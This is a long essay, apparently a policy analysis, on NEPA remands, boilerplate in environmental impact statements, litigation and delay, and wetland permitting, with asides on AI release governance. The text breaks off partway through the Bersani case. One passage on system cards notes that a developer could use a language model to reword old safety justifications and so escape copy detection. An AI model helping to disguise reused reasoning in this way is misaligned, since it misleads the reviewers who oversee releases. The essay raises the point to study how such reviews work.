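A court that finds a fault usually sends the decision back to the agency, a step called remand, and it may also block the project in the meantime. The agency can then reach the same result with better reasons. These five cases ended in different ways:

| Case | What happened after the ruling | Did the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| Chenery (1943) | The SEC again denied the managers equal treatment, this time relying on its own judgement | No |
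| Overton Park (1971) | In 1973 the Secretary declined to approve the route | Yes, the motorway never crossed the park |
| Metcalf (2000) | NOAA wrote a new assessment and approved whaling again; the Ninth Circuit rejected that too | Only after many years: the government approved a limited hunt in 2024, following a full EIS |
| Census (2019) | The government printed the forms without the question and gathered other agencies' records instead | Yes, it adopted the option that the Census Bureau had recommended |
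| DACA (2020) | The Department did not complete a second termination before the presidency changed hands in January 2021 | Yes, the programme survived |

These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, and the changes in the table are weak evidence of whether officials reconsidered. In Memphis, the Secretary had to satisfy the stricter parkland statute, which better reasons alone could not do. On the day of the census ruling, SCOTUSblog reported that the government needed to finalise the forms for printing by the end of the month, three days later. DACA survived because of an election. In the other two cases, the agencies faced no such obstacle and first responded by making the same decision again.

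Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in the first *Chenery* case, predicted that the remand would only make the SEC "use more words", because the Court agreed that the agency had the power to do what it had done. He warned that demands for ever more detailed findings could bog agencies down in a "quagmire of minutiae". When the case came back four years later as *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, the Court upheld the new order. Justice Frank Murphy wrote the opinion, although he had joined Black's dissent the first time.

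Kavanaugh made a similar complaint about DACA, saying that the only practical consequence of the remand appeared to be "some delay". Justice Samuel Alito objected that the courts had kept the policy in place for an entire presidential term without holding that the government could not end it. Alito proved closer to the truth, because a delay can prevent an agency with a deadline from carrying out its decision, even if the only legal flaw was in the explanation.

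A more basic objection is that the people who write the second explanation already know what answer they want. NOAA's new whaling assessment considered four alternatives, including no action, but NOAA described its objective as accommodating treaty whaling rights "to the fullest extent possible" without threatening the gray whale population. Taking no action was unlikely from the start to meet that objective, though NOAA's treaty obligations to the Makah may well justify it.

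The main argument for remand is that it leaves policy to the agency. If a badly explained decision could never return, judges would in effect be choosing policy on the basis of how well officials write. Frankfurter insisted that the Court was not imposing "any trammels" on the SEC's powers, only asking it to use them openly. In the second Chenery order, the SEC could no longer attribute its rule to old court decisions, as it had in the first. It had to defend the rule as its own policy, which investors and Congress could criticise and which the SEC would find awkward to abandon in the next case. Remand also gives other agencies an incentive to do the work before they decide, because a careless explanation can send a decision back to them. That incentive has been weaker in NEPA cases since Seven County, because an agency no longer necessarily loses its approval when its EIS is defective.

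Black did not always oppose remand. In Chenery he thought the SEC's reasons were already clear, but in Overton Park he wanted the case to go straight back to the Secretary, because the record contained "not one word" to show that the Secretary had tried to obey the statute. His two opinions suggest that remand is worth the delay when officials never considered the question, because they may learn something from considering it, but achieves much less when they did consider it and explained themselves badly. However, a judge who sees only the agency's record often cannot tell which happened.

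### Commitment before an AI release

An AI developer can commit itself to a release long before anyone signs the approval. An announced launch date is the weakest commitment, since a company can miss it if it accepts some damage to its reputation. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though it had planned an October release. A contract that promises customers a particular model by a particular day, with penalties for delay, is more like NOAA's agreement with the Makah, because the people assessing the model know that an unfavourable finding would put the company in breach. Internal use is easier to overlook. Once hundreds of engineers rely on a model to write code, the company has already accepted some of its risks, and withdrawing it after a review would disrupt their work. Publishing a model's parameters is the clearest case because the company cannot recall them, so an analysis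 of staged access finished the following week cannot affect the decision.

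## How much of an impact statement is copied text, and does copying matter?

An agency can finish its analysis on time and still learn little from it, because its writers may have copied much of the text from an earlier project. Copying is easier to prove than insincerity, but the amount found depends on how it is measured. A count that requires twenty identical words in a row gives a lower figure than one that allows for a changed place name. Which sentences the writers copied matters more than how much they copied, and researchers have begun to study this by computer.

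### How a computer finds copied passages

*Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents* (Scott, Marantz and Ulibarri, 2022) compares 1,015 final environmental impact statements that 22 agencies published from 2013 to 2020, taken from the Environmental Protection Agency's public database. According to the data description, *Plain-text conversions of U.S. Final Environmental Impact Statements from 2013-2020* (2021), the dataset excludes statements that one agency adopted from another. Where two agencies filed almost identical documents for the same project, it includes only the first. The study therefore measures copying between different projects, which is harder to explain than two agencies sharing one analysis.

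The researchers used local alignment, a method that biologists use to match stretches of genomes and proteins, as *GNAT* (2023) explains. It looks for the best-matching stretch within two texts and ignores the rest. Two invented passages about wind farms show how it works:

- **Farm A:** "The nearest nest is six miles away. Noise would be temporary and would have no significant effect on eagles."
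- **Farm B:** "Surveyors found two nests beside the site. Noise would be temporary and would have no significant effect on nesting eagles."

In the classic version, called Smith-Waterman, a program compares every word of one passage with every word of the other. Suppose a matching word earns 2 points, while a mismatched or extra word costs 1. The best score for a stretch that ends at word *i* of the first passage and word *j* of the second is

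H(i, j) = max{0, H(i−1, j−1) + s, H(i−1, j) − 1, H(i, j−1) − 1}

where *s* is 2 if the two words match and −1 if they don't. The score can never fall below zero, so the different opening sentences cost nothing. It starts to rise at "Noise" and reaches 22 after eleven matching words. The extra word "nesting" lowers it to 21, and "eagles" brings it to 23. The program reports a match for 12 of the first passage's 19 words, or 63%.

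That result is correct, but it does not show whether the copying was reasonable. The shared conclusion is plausible when the nearest nest is six miles away, but it needs an argument when two nests are beside the site, and the nest locations are in the text that does not match.

A set of 1,015 statements contains more than 514,000 pairs, so a full word-by-word comparison would be very slow. *STEREO* (2021), which searched 4.2 million scientific publications for reused text, describes a common shortcut. The program first finds short runs of words that two documents share, then extends and joins them. This catches a copied passage even if someone has inserted a sentence in the middle. The alignment step still took 3.5 months of computing time. For smaller collections, Li and Mullen's *Detect Text Reuse and Document Similarity* provides free software that includes a version of the Smith-Waterman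 alignment algorithm for ordinary prose.

### Who reuses text

Scott and colleagues tested whether text reuse varied with the agency, the authors, the project's type and location, and the involvement of consulting firms. They found reuse mainly where standard language had a clear practical reason, or where two statements shared authors or consultants. They concluded that agencies mostly do not write these documents just to satisfy the procedure. An agency that handles many similar projects can also carry what it learned from one to the next.

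The first half of that finding supports their conclusion better than the second. A consultant who reuses one mine's noise analysis in another mine's impact statement may be passing on expertise or just saving time, and both would look the same in the data. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014) found a similar pattern among scientists. Overlapping text was about ten times as common between articles that shared an author as between articles linked only by a citation, and about a hundred times as common as between articles with neither link. Scientists in many disciplines routinely reuse descriptions of their equipment and procedures, which few people consider a failure to think.

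In an earlier conference paper, *Use of Boilerplate Language in Regulatory Documents*, Ulibarri, Marantz and Scott (2019) noted that standard text frees staff for other tasks but can make a document harder for the public to understand. An average across a thousand statements cannot show which effect matters more, because a statement may contain 400 pages of harmless repetition and one copied sentence on which the decision depends.

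### Landslides and gas pipelines

*Recycled text and risk communication in natural gas pipeline environmental impact assessments* (Hileman, Angst and colleagues, 2021) is a narrower study that compared the copied text with the danger it described. It covered 46 large pipelines, nearly all at least 100 miles long, that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved between 1997 and 2019. It measured risk as the number of miles that crossed ground with a high landslide risk. Half the pipelines had no such miles, and the Mountain Valley Pipeline in Virginia and West Virginia had the most, at 225.6.

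They then extracted the sentences about landslides from each assessment's section on geologic hazards. Two assessments did not discuss landslides there, which left 44 texts and 946 pairs to compare. The researchers weighted each word in a text by the number of times it appeared, multiplied by the natural logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number containing the word. A word that appears in all 44 texts gets a weight of zero, because the logarithm of 1 is zero, while each use of a word found in only 11 texts counts for about 1.39. Comparing the weights for two texts gives a score from 0 to 1. The method ignores word order, so a score of 0.36 does not mean that 36% of the text is copied.

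The median similarity score was 0.19 among pipelines with no high-risk ground, 0.25 among those with up to 36 miles of it, and 0.36 among those with more than 54. Some of that rise is expected because riskier pipelines had more sentences about landslides and so more chances to overlap. Hileman and colleagues therefore built a statistical model that predicted each pair's similarity from location, risk and number of sentences. About 7% of pairs scored above the model's 86% range, but roughly that many would do so by chance if the range describes where individual pairs should fall.

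The pattern among those pairs is better evidence. A loose cluster of about a dozen pipelines, all approved between 2006 and 2010, used very similar language despite large differences in landslide risk. This suggests that when a team wrote an assessment, and which earlier documents it had to hand, influenced the text more than the ground did. The researchers also compared individual passages:

| Pipelines | Miles of high-risk ground | What the assessments share |
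|---|---|---|
| Gulf Crossing and Midcontinent Express | 28.2 and 84.9 | A nearly identical paragraph on what causes slopes to fail |
| Constitution and Mountain Valley | 0 and 225.6 | The same sentence pattern, with different mileages and risk ratings |
| ETC Tiger and Midcontinent Express | 0 and 84.9 | The same promises about erosion control and special construction methods on slopes |

Hileman and colleagues object that a reader cannot tell how serious the risk is without opening several other assessments. They accept that some standard text is sensible, and they do not accuse FERC of neglecting its duty. The sample contains only approved pipelines, so it cannot show whether clearer writing would have led FERC to reject any.

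### When copying hides a missing judgement

Most of the paragraph that Gulf Crossing and Midcontinent Express share is harmless, because rain, steep ground and heavy machinery make landslides more likely in both Texas and Mississippi. But it also says that the builders had chosen generally flat sites for the compressor stations and other facilities, and that slopes there should therefore hold. That claim depends on the particular sites, so somebody had to check it for each pipeline, and readers can't tell from the identical wording whether anybody did.

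The landslide passages in the Constitution and Mountain Valley assessments both begin, "Several locations were identified as having", and go on to list mileages. Constitution's passage describes low and moderate risk, while Mountain Valley's reports about 203 miles of high risk. Neither passage compares its figures with those of other pipelines, so readers aren't told that 203 miles was a lot for a pipeline in this sample. Mountain Valley has since had numerous landslides along its route.

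The shared promises about precautions are the most troubling. ETC Tiger crossed no high-risk ground and Midcontinent Express crossed almost 85 miles of it, yet both assessments list the same precautions in the same words. The precautions may be right for both routes, because a good construction method can work on many slopes. But someone who reads only one assessment will probably assume that engineers planned the precautions specifically for that route.

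Copied text is harmless when its truth does not depend on the project, as with a description of how a noise meter works. Copied conclusions, such as "minor", "not significant" or "not practicable", need checking. For example, if the writers could double the miles of dangerous ground a project crosses without having to reconsider their conclusion, they probably did not base it on the mileage.

### Where judges draw the line

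Courts allow agencies to reuse analysis. The Baltimore Gas case of 1983 concerned regulators' assumption that nuclear waste stores would never leak. The regulators had calculated the effects of the fuel cycle once and put them in a table to use for every reactor licence. The Supreme Court approved this generic method because the effects of producing fuel and storing waste hardly depend on where a reactor stands, so repeating the same argument for each plant would have achieved nothing.

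Logging is different because its effects depend on where it happens. In Klamath-Siskiyou Wildlands Center v. Bureau of Land Management (2004), the Ninth Circuit reviewed environmental assessments for two of four timber sales that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) planned in one Oregon watershed. The BLM had to consider the combined effects of all the logging on the watershed. Its tables mostly labeled conditions as improving, degrading or staying the same, and changes as minor or major, without the data behind those labels. The court held that adding up the acres to be logged was necessary but did not describe what would happen to the land and water. The pipeline assessments have the same weakness when they report only the miles of dangerous ground.

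The BLM also relied on broader plans it had written earlier. The judges rejected this because those plans did not analyse the combined effects of these particular sales. Without that analysis, the BLM would have lost even if every sentence had been new. An agency can copy a paragraph and still win, provided the paragraph addresses the question for the project under review.

Comparing documents cannot reveal every gap of this kind. *Fund for Animals v. Hall* (Gwin 2011) recounts an earlier ruling against the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which had opened or expanded hunting on sixty wildlife refuges without considering the cumulative effect. The studies for all sixty refuges could have been original and carefully written and still have left out that effect.

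Since Seven County, judges have had to defer more to agencies on how much detail to include. A complaint that a passage is generic will probably fail unless opponents can name a project-specific fact it omits.

### Shorter, plainer or by reference

Length is a separate problem from copying, although boilerplate and the fear of lawsuits both add to it. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) regulations of 1978 set a normal limit of 150 pages for the text of a final EIS, or 300 for unusually large or complex proposals. Agencies largely ignored these limits. CEQ (2019) found that final statements averaged 669 pages, with a median of 445, and that only a quarter had 299 pages or fewer. CEQ (2020) found that final statements were on average 86 pages longer than their drafts.

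In 2023 Congress wrote page limits into the statute. An EIS may have no more than 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex, and an environmental assessment no more than 75. Citations and appendices do not count, so an agency can comply by moving material into appendices. This may help a reader who wants only the main comparison, but a reader who wants to know why an option failed might have to search 900 pages of appendices.

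A page limit also leaves the agency to choose what to cut. It could delete the standard account of wetland law or the paragraph explaining why this wetland matters. A hurried agency has some reason to cut the paragraph about this wetland first, because it takes more work to write and is easier for opponents to attack in court.

Little evidence shows that shorter statements lead to better decisions. *Does size matter?* examined 49 Brazilian statements averaging 2,993 pages and found that descriptions of existing conditions took up the most space. Even the summaries for ordinary readers averaged 94 pages. The paper questioned whether fixed length limits suit large projects, because length varied with a project's size, sector and location. It did not measure whether length affected the quality of decisions, and called for research on that question.

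Plain-language rules have a poor record too. CEQ's regulations required plain language from 1978, but *Reader-Friendly Environmental Documents* (Mattern, 2009) reported that 78% of respondents in a survey by highway officials and engineering companies still saw a problem with the quality of environmental documents. In an experiment at the University of Illinois, over 70% of readers scored no better than chance on two measures of understanding, and strong readers did only slightly better than weak ones. The experiment dates from 1996, but it suggests that long words are not the only difficulty. A reader can understand every word of "203 miles of high susceptibility" and still not know whether to worry. Mattern also quotes a judge who told the US Army Corps of Engineers to explain a conclusion "in plain English". The judge was partly complaining that the Corps had not shown how it reached the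 conclusion.

Agencies can avoid copying by incorporating an earlier document by reference, which lets readers see which analysis is old and how old it is. The 2023 amendments let agencies rely on a broad programmatic review for five years without re-examining it, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. But a citation can hide a missing judgement, as copied text can. In Kern v. Bureau of Land Management (2002), the BLM relied on its own guidelines for controlling a root disease that kills Port Orford cedars. The Ninth Circuit refused to let those guidelines replace an analysis in the EIS because they had never gone through environmental review.

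### Environmental reviews drafted with AI

Language models can produce standard text faster than consultants can. The US Department of Energy's PermitAI project builds tools for environmental reviews. Partner agencies were testing some of them when Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2025) reported on a practitioner workshop. The campaign article *AI Is Entering Federal Permitting. Public Oversight Must Keep Up* lists tools that search old reviews, process public comments and draft sections of new documents. The laboratory's collection now holds more than 120,000 searchable documents.

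Researchers have also moved from testing whether models can read these documents to testing whether they can write them. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) tested models with questions about existing statements. A newer benchmark, DraftNEPABench, evaluates AI systems that write particular subsections from detailed instructions. According to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026), such a system can gather facts from several references and cite the original sources so an expert can check them. These citations help with factual errors but are less useful for a conclusion such as "no significant effect", because the cited source may be an old statement in which somebody else reached that conclusion about another place.

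Environmental professionals have warned that agencies already receive AI-generated documents with invented citations, references to the wrong regulations and generic passages that ignore the site. They have not published a count, so it is unclear how common these errors are. A better-documented failure comes from outside environmental law. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Department of Health and Human Services had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that do not exist. These citations appeared where the law required evidence. Invented evidence is worse than boilerplate, because a copied paragraph was usually true of an earlier project.

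Saren (2025), in *Using AI in NEPA Review*, argues that courts may be especially likely to reject AI-assisted reviews that lack traceable reasoning or meaningful public input. Saren also notes that pressure for shorter documents and faster reviews encourages agencies to use AI tools before they have set rules for them. The prediction about courts is less certain because it relies partly on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended deference to agencies' readings of the law, while Seven County increased deference on the factual and technical choices that make up most of an EIS. An invented citation should still be risky for an agency, since a judge can see that a study does not exist without any technical expertise.

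### Could the same method work on AI system cards?

Nobody appears to have published a comparable measurement of text reuse in AI system cards. Studies of financial documents suggest that the results would be hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why We Need Mutual Fund Boilerplate* describes an analysis of more than 23,000 fund filings, in which roughly 80% of the language on strategy and main risks was the same from year to year. The post does not treat this as a sign that the system is failing, because a fund that keeps its strategy has little reason to describe it differently, and the repetition makes a change in wording easier to notice. By contrast, *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking* found that companies going public faced more lawsuits when their documents contained more generic text. That is a correlation, and riskier companies may use standard language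 more often to hide their risks.

Researchers could compare system cards to see which paragraphs a developer carried over from one model to the next, and whether those paragraphs changed when the test results did. Identical descriptions of safeguards can be accurate. For example, Anthropic deployed Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. An identical explanation of why a risk is acceptable would be more suspicious if the newer model had scored much closer to a dangerous threshold. Researchers could look for such cases by comparing both text and risk, as Hileman and colleagues did, although this would be harder because developers use different tests and a single company publishes few cards.

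The measurement could not show whether anyone at the company had considered another way of releasing the model, because most cards contain little text about rejected options. It would also miss reasoning that had been copied and reworded. Local alignment depends on matching words, so a developer could easily use a language model to reword an old justification for every launch and still get a low score for copying.

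## Does writing alternatives down change decisions, and at what cost?

An agency can write an impact statement without any boilerplate and still do what it had already planned. In the Sandy Butte ski resort case, the Supreme Court called NEPA's procedures "almost certain" to affect decisions, but it cited no data. Researchers have since collected data by comparing early proposals with the projects that agencies approved. They know more about lawsuits and delays, which are easier to count.

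Suppose a highway agency wants to build a road through a marsh and has to study the alternatives. Four things can happen:

- It chooses a different option, such as a route around the marsh.
- It keeps the route but adds mitigation, such as culverts that let the water through.
- It drops the road before publishing anything.
- It builds the road as planned.

Mitigation measures are easy to count, but their value is hard to judge. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Much more than you ever wanted to know about NEPA* describes how the Federal Aviation Administration required SpaceX to take more than 75 actions to reduce the effects of its orbital launch programme at Boca Chica, Texas. One was to pay $5,000 a year towards a scheme that lends out fishing tackle. A researcher who only counted the actions would record a major change, even though this payment does nothing to reduce launch noise.

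### Proposals that disappear

If officials abandon a road because they expect its environmental study to go badly, there will be no study for anyone to examine. Kenneth Weiner, an environmental lawyer, believes this influence is large. In *Are the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) Rules Immutable* (2015), he credits the NEPA process with better proposals and says it has "avoided many bad projects". He gives no count, and one would probably be hard to produce. A critic could just as easily say that companies abandon good projects to avoid years of review, and those projects would be equally hard to count.

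Official figures also omit some proposals that got further, because CEQ leaves withdrawn and cancelled EISs out of its data on how long reviews take. In 2024 it began requiring agencies to publish a notice when they withdrew an EIS, but that rule ended in 2025 with the rest of the CEQ regulations. Even a complete set of notices would have covered only proposals that agencies had already announced publicly.

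An AI company's records would also miss changes made before the documentation began. Suppose a product manager plans a general release, learns that she will have to explain in writing why vetted access would not be enough, and switches to vetted access before anyone starts a record. The record would show only that the company proposed and approved vetted access, so the requirement to write down alternatives would appear to have had no effect.

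Researchers also lack a fair comparison between projects that had an EIS and similar projects that didn't, because agencies write an EIS when they expect serious harm. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau 2026) found that 91% of about 32,000 energy-related reviews were categorical exclusions, and that larger solar projects were more likely to get a closer review. Comparing solar projects that had an EIS with those that didn't would therefore mostly compare large projects with small ones. Congress excused some oil and gas drilling from fuller review in 2005, but those wells aren't a fair comparison either, because the exemption mainly covered small sites and places that agencies had already studied.

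### From the first proposal to the final decision

The best evidence that reviews change projects comes from oil and gas fields in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming. In *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, Ruple and Capone (2016) compared the projects companies first proposed with those agencies approved, and found that the approved versions did substantially less environmental damage. Ruple and Capone (2016) later noted in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction* that some of the largest reductions were in the amount of land the projects would disturb. Most of the improvement came between the draft and the final EIS, when the public comments and the agency responds.

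Reductions were also larger when statements considered more alternatives. This is rare direct evidence on alternatives, but it has two possible explanations. Officials may have found better designs because they considered more options, or they may have studied more alternatives for the largest and most disputed projects, which also had the most to cut.

The comparison also assumes that the company meant to carry out its first proposal. A company that expects to bargain might ask for 400 wells when it wants 250, and the review would then get credit for removing 150 wells that nobody meant to drill. The comparison can also miss a real reduction, because a company that expects objections might ask for only 250 wells from the start. Other laws, such as those on clean air and endangered species, force changes too. Ruple and Capone accept that these laws may explain part of the reduction but argue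 that they can't explain all of it.

Their second article compares 16 revised BLM land-use plans in the same four states with the rules they replaced, which served as the no-action alternative. The new plans applied stricter protections to significantly more land, while the numbers of wells and jobs rose slightly. This is weaker evidence about NEPA, because an agency that replaces an old plan may add protections whether or not it has to write an EIS. The statistical tests also checked only for changes towards less harm. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, helped pay for the research but took no part in its design.

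A California study was less encouraging. Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, asked whether public comments changed the statements for 27 water and energy projects. They trained a program to recognise seven subjects, such as water, habitat and climate change, using sentences from thousands of other environmental documents, plus unrelated Wikipedia articles as examples of irrelevant text. They then used it to measure how much of each draft, set of comments and final statement dealt with each subject.

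They expected a subject that worried the public to take up more of the final statement than of the draft. The comments often emphasised different subjects from the draft, but none of the seven subjects' shares changed significantly between the draft and the final statement.

Both results may be right, because the studies measured different things. If a company cuts its plan from 400 wells to 250, officials can change the numbers in the EIS without adding a sentence, and the program would not detect the change. It would also miss a conclusion that changed from "not significant" to "significant". Ulibarri and colleagues read some of the statements themselves and saw no substantial reversals of that kind. But they did not measure the severity of the effects, where Ruple and Capone found the improvement.

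They also noticed that agencies often considered ten or more alternatives at the start but carried only a few into the draft, sometimes just the no-action option, the proposal and a small variation on the proposal. Even when the draft listed several, "only one or two options are truly in play". This is an impression rather than a count, but it suggests that alternatives mostly influence decisions before the draft appears, when outsiders can see least.

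The people who prepare an impact statement may influence decisions more than the statement itself does. Ulibarri and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Hansen and others, which found that an impact statement had little effect on final decisions, but that the working group formed to prepare it did influence them. For example, an engineer who hears a biologist's objection in a meeting can change a road's planned route before anyone writes the relevant chapter.

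In 1997, CEQ reviewed NEPA's first 25 years, largely by asking people who had worked with the law. It concluded that NEPA had made agencies consider the environment and had brought the public into their decisions. It also heard that agencies sometimes consulted people after in effect making a decision, and that some treated the document as an end in itself. Participants can describe how a decision unfolded, but they can only guess what they would have decided without the law.

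Alternatives are also hard to compare if the forecasts about them are vague. A forecast that either of two routes will have "some effect" on fish does little to help an official choose between them. In 1987 Paul Culhane, Paul Friesema and Janice Beecher published an audit that checked 239 forecasts from 29 impact statements against what happened. Few forecasts were clearly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly accurate, and many were too vague to be proved wrong.

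### How often do opponents sue, and who wins?

Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, counted 1,499 NEPA lawsuits filed from 2001 to 2013, or about 115 a year. They estimated that agencies made roughly 51,000 NEPA decisions a year, so opponents challenged about one in 450 in court. Defenders of the law often cite this rate.

Most of those 51,000 decisions were categorical exclusions, which few people would want to challenge. Full environmental impact statements are challenged more often. Ruple and Race found 452 court rulings on the adequacy of 2,803 final statements, or about one for every six. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found that 28% of the major projects that needed a full statement faced lawsuits before construction. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours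 changing the law, does not dispute Ruple and Race's data but thinks it supports reform.

The one-in-450 figure is also rough, because the government doesn't keep a central count of its decisions. Ruple and Race inferred that agencies wrote about 2,560 environmental assessments a year, while a CEQ study quoted by the Center for Growth and Opportunity gave a range of 11,308 to 13,205. A higher total would make lawsuits look even rarer overall but would not change the rate for impact statements.

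Several groups have recorded who wins NEPA lawsuits. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* covers only appeals, and Legal Planet, an environmental law blog, objected that this leaves out cases that ended in a trial court. The institute later included trial courts in *The Procedural Hangover*. Lawyers also publish annual surveys of appeals court decisions. Hudson counted 24 decisions for 2020 in *NEPA Case Law—2020*, and Danko, Hernandez and Wagner counted 32 for 2025 in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, well above the usual 23.

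| Source | Cases | How agencies fared |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | Trial and appeals courts, 2001–2013 | Won 63%, lost 19%, neutral outcome in 18% |
| Breakthrough Institute | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Won about 80% |
| Breakthrough Institute | More than 1,400 trial and appeals cases | 26% of rulings found a flaw and ordered a remedy |
| Hudson | Appeals courts, 2020 | Won 79% |
| Danko and colleagues | Appeals courts, 2025 | Won 71%, or 81% counting each partial win as half |

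The figures are closer than they seem. Excluding neutral outcomes, many of which were settlements, agencies won 77% of the cases in Ruple and Race's data. In 2025, agencies won eight of nine challenges over alternatives and lost part of the ninth, about the Willow oil project. Danko and colleagues put agencies' overall success rate after Seven County at 92%.

Agencies can settle the cases they expect to lose, and judges apply a lenient standard to the rest, so agencies' high win rate does not show that the lawsuits were baseless. A study that Ruple and Race cite found that environmental groups won 35% of their cases in trial courts, compared with 16% for other opponents. Agencies may also win because the threat of a lawsuit made them write a careful analysis, so their win rate does not show that the threat has no effect.

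### Time and money

The median time from the first notice to the final environmental impact statement fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.2 years in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The share finished within two years rose from 24% to 41%. The two-year deadline Congress set in 2023 probably explains little of the drop, since agencies had started many of these statements before then.

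People who quote a longer time are often using the older mean of 4.5 years, which runs to the record of decision. Counting to that point adds nearly three months in a typical case, and a few reviews lasting more than a decade pull the mean up. The newer figures are also flawed because they leave out unfinished reviews, so a burst of quick ones can lower the median while difficult cases are still pending. The figures also include periods when work had stopped, for instance because the company had changed its plans.

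A lawsuit can last almost as long as the review. The Breakthrough Institute's later study found that the median project spent one year and seven months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. A House Natural Resources Committee hearing memo (2025) put the average for litigation over an EIS at 4.2 years. The institute's study of appeals also gives a figure of 4.2 years, but it counts from when the agency publishes its environmental document, not from when somebody sues. That study also includes environmental assessments and leaves out cases that ended in a trial court.

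A lawsuit doesn't automatically stop a project, so time in court is not always delay. Ruple and Race found that opponents obtained a temporary court order in 128 of the 1,499 lawsuits, or about 9%. However, a bank may refuse to lend until a case is over, and a project stalled for that reason would not be counted among the 128.

An EIS typically costs between $250,000 and $2 million, according to estimates in a 2014 report by the US Government Accountability Office. Delaying the project can cost far more. If a company has already borrowed and spent $300 million at 7% interest, a one-year delay costs it $21 million in interest, more than ten times the upper estimate for the EIS. The delay also postpones the project's benefits to the public and any damage it would do.

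Rushing an environmental review may not save time. Ruple and Capone found that draft land-use plans that the Bureau of Land Management rushed were more likely to need a supplement later, which added far more time than the rushing had saved. Ruple and Race found that faster agencies seemed to face more lawsuits. The Forest Service took a median of 2.9 years to complete an environmental impact statement and faced 1.4 times its expected share of lawsuits over such statements, while the Federal Highway Administration took 6.9 years and faced 0.3 times its share. But they had figures for only eight agencies, so the pattern could easily be chance, and logging may attract more determined opponents than roads do.

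Agencies can save time by studying a whole programme once and then writing shorter reviews for each site. Zapatka and Landau found that these site reviews were faster than a full environmental impact statement, but they did not count the time spent on the programme-wide study.

### The dispute over whether it is worth it

Critics argue that NEPA favours anyone who wants nothing to happen. Opponents can stop a project without winning in court, because a long case may exhaust its funding or outlast its political support. They can also keep naming effects or alternatives that the agency left out, so it studies everything in self-defence. The White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026) describes the law as "weaponized" to delay permits. The Center for Growth and Opportunity blames judges for the defensive paperwork, since a court that finds nothing wrong with a decision can still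 cancel it over a gap in the EIS, though *Seven County* has weakened that complaint.

The Breakthrough Institute's main example is the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan to thin and burn about 7,000 acres of California forest to reduce wildfire risk. In 2013 an environmental group sued over the plan's effects on the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge found that the agency had not developed a reasonable range of alternatives, among other faults, and halted the work. The judge lifted the order in March 2018, after the agency supplied more information, and an appeals court ruled for the Forest Service in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the entire site, probably destroying owl habitat.

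The institute concedes that nobody can say how much the delay contributed to the fire. The court's order lasted about 13 months and ended more than two years before the fire. The appeal may have discouraged the Forest Service from starting sooner, but the lawsuit alone may not explain why the work had barely begun by then.

Defenders reply that other factors delay projects more often. The Center for Progressive Reform concluded from its own review that environmental studies are rarely the main cause of delay. Zapatka and Landau point to financing, staff shortages, supply chains and local opposition. Defenders also argue that companies and officials make better plans when they expect to explain them in public, so the benefits begin before any document appears.

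Opponents challenge very few federal decisions, but they often challenge the large projects that need an environmental impact statement, so no single litigation rate applies to all decisions. Agencies win most cases, and they now finish these statements faster than in 2019. In the oil and gas study, the approved projects were less harmful than the first proposals, although the figures do not show how much of the improvement NEPA caused.

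We can't tell from the data whether anticipating review improves proposals or whether fear of delay stops good ones, because both claims depend on plans that were never published. Nor can we tell whether the benefits justify the drawbacks. Even with an exact count of the animals saved and the months lost, people would disagree about how much delay is acceptable to save an animal.

If few agencies change course, that may be because NEPA doesn't require them to. A small effect on decisions therefore doesn't prove that writing alternatives down is useless.

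## Would a duty to choose the safer option work better than a duty to discuss it?

NEPA lets an agency study an alternative, admit that it is safer and then reject it. Some other laws, including the parkland statute that kept the motorway out of the Memphis park, forbid a project if a good enough alternative exists. Under these laws, applicants who admit that such an alternative exists lose the project, so they have a much stronger reason to make every alternative look unworkable. The outcome then depends heavily on who has to prove whether a good enough alternative exists, and on what happens when nobody can be sure.

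### Building on a wetland

Under the US Clean Water Act, a developer who wants to fill a wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can veto it. The federal regulation *Restrictions on discharge* (eCFR) prohibits the filling if a "practicable alternative" would do less harm to the aquatic ecosystem, unless that alternative has other serious environmental drawbacks. An alternative is practicable if it is available and the developer could carry it out, considering cost, existing technology and logistics "in light of overall project purposes". It can be on land the developer doesn't own but could reasonably obtain. Officials call the option that passes this test the least environmentally damaging practicable alternative.

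If a project doesn't need to be in or near a wetland, the Corps presumes that practicable sites exist elsewhere. For any project in a wetland, it also presumes that practicable alternatives elsewhere would do less harm. The applicant must clearly demonstrate otherwise to overcome either presumption. Both apply to a shopping mall, but only the second applies to a marina.

The regulations, as J. J. Keller reproduces them, also treat a proposal as non-compliant if there isn't enough information to judge it. A developer who has not looked for other sites therefore has a problem even if nobody can name one, whereas under NEPA opponents often have to identify the missing alternative themselves.

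### The mall at Sweedens Swamp

The Second Circuit's *Bersani v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1988) concerned an alternative that may have disappeared before the developer applied for a permit. The Pyramid Companies wanted to fill or alter 32 acres of Sweedens Swamp, a 49.5-acre red maple swamp in South Attleboro, Massachusetts, to build a shopping mall. The alternative was a dry site in North Attleboro, but a rival developer began buying options on it in July 1983. Pyramid applied for its permit in August 1984. It said it had started looking for land in September 1983, while the EPA said it had started in the spring of 1983, before the rival began buying options.

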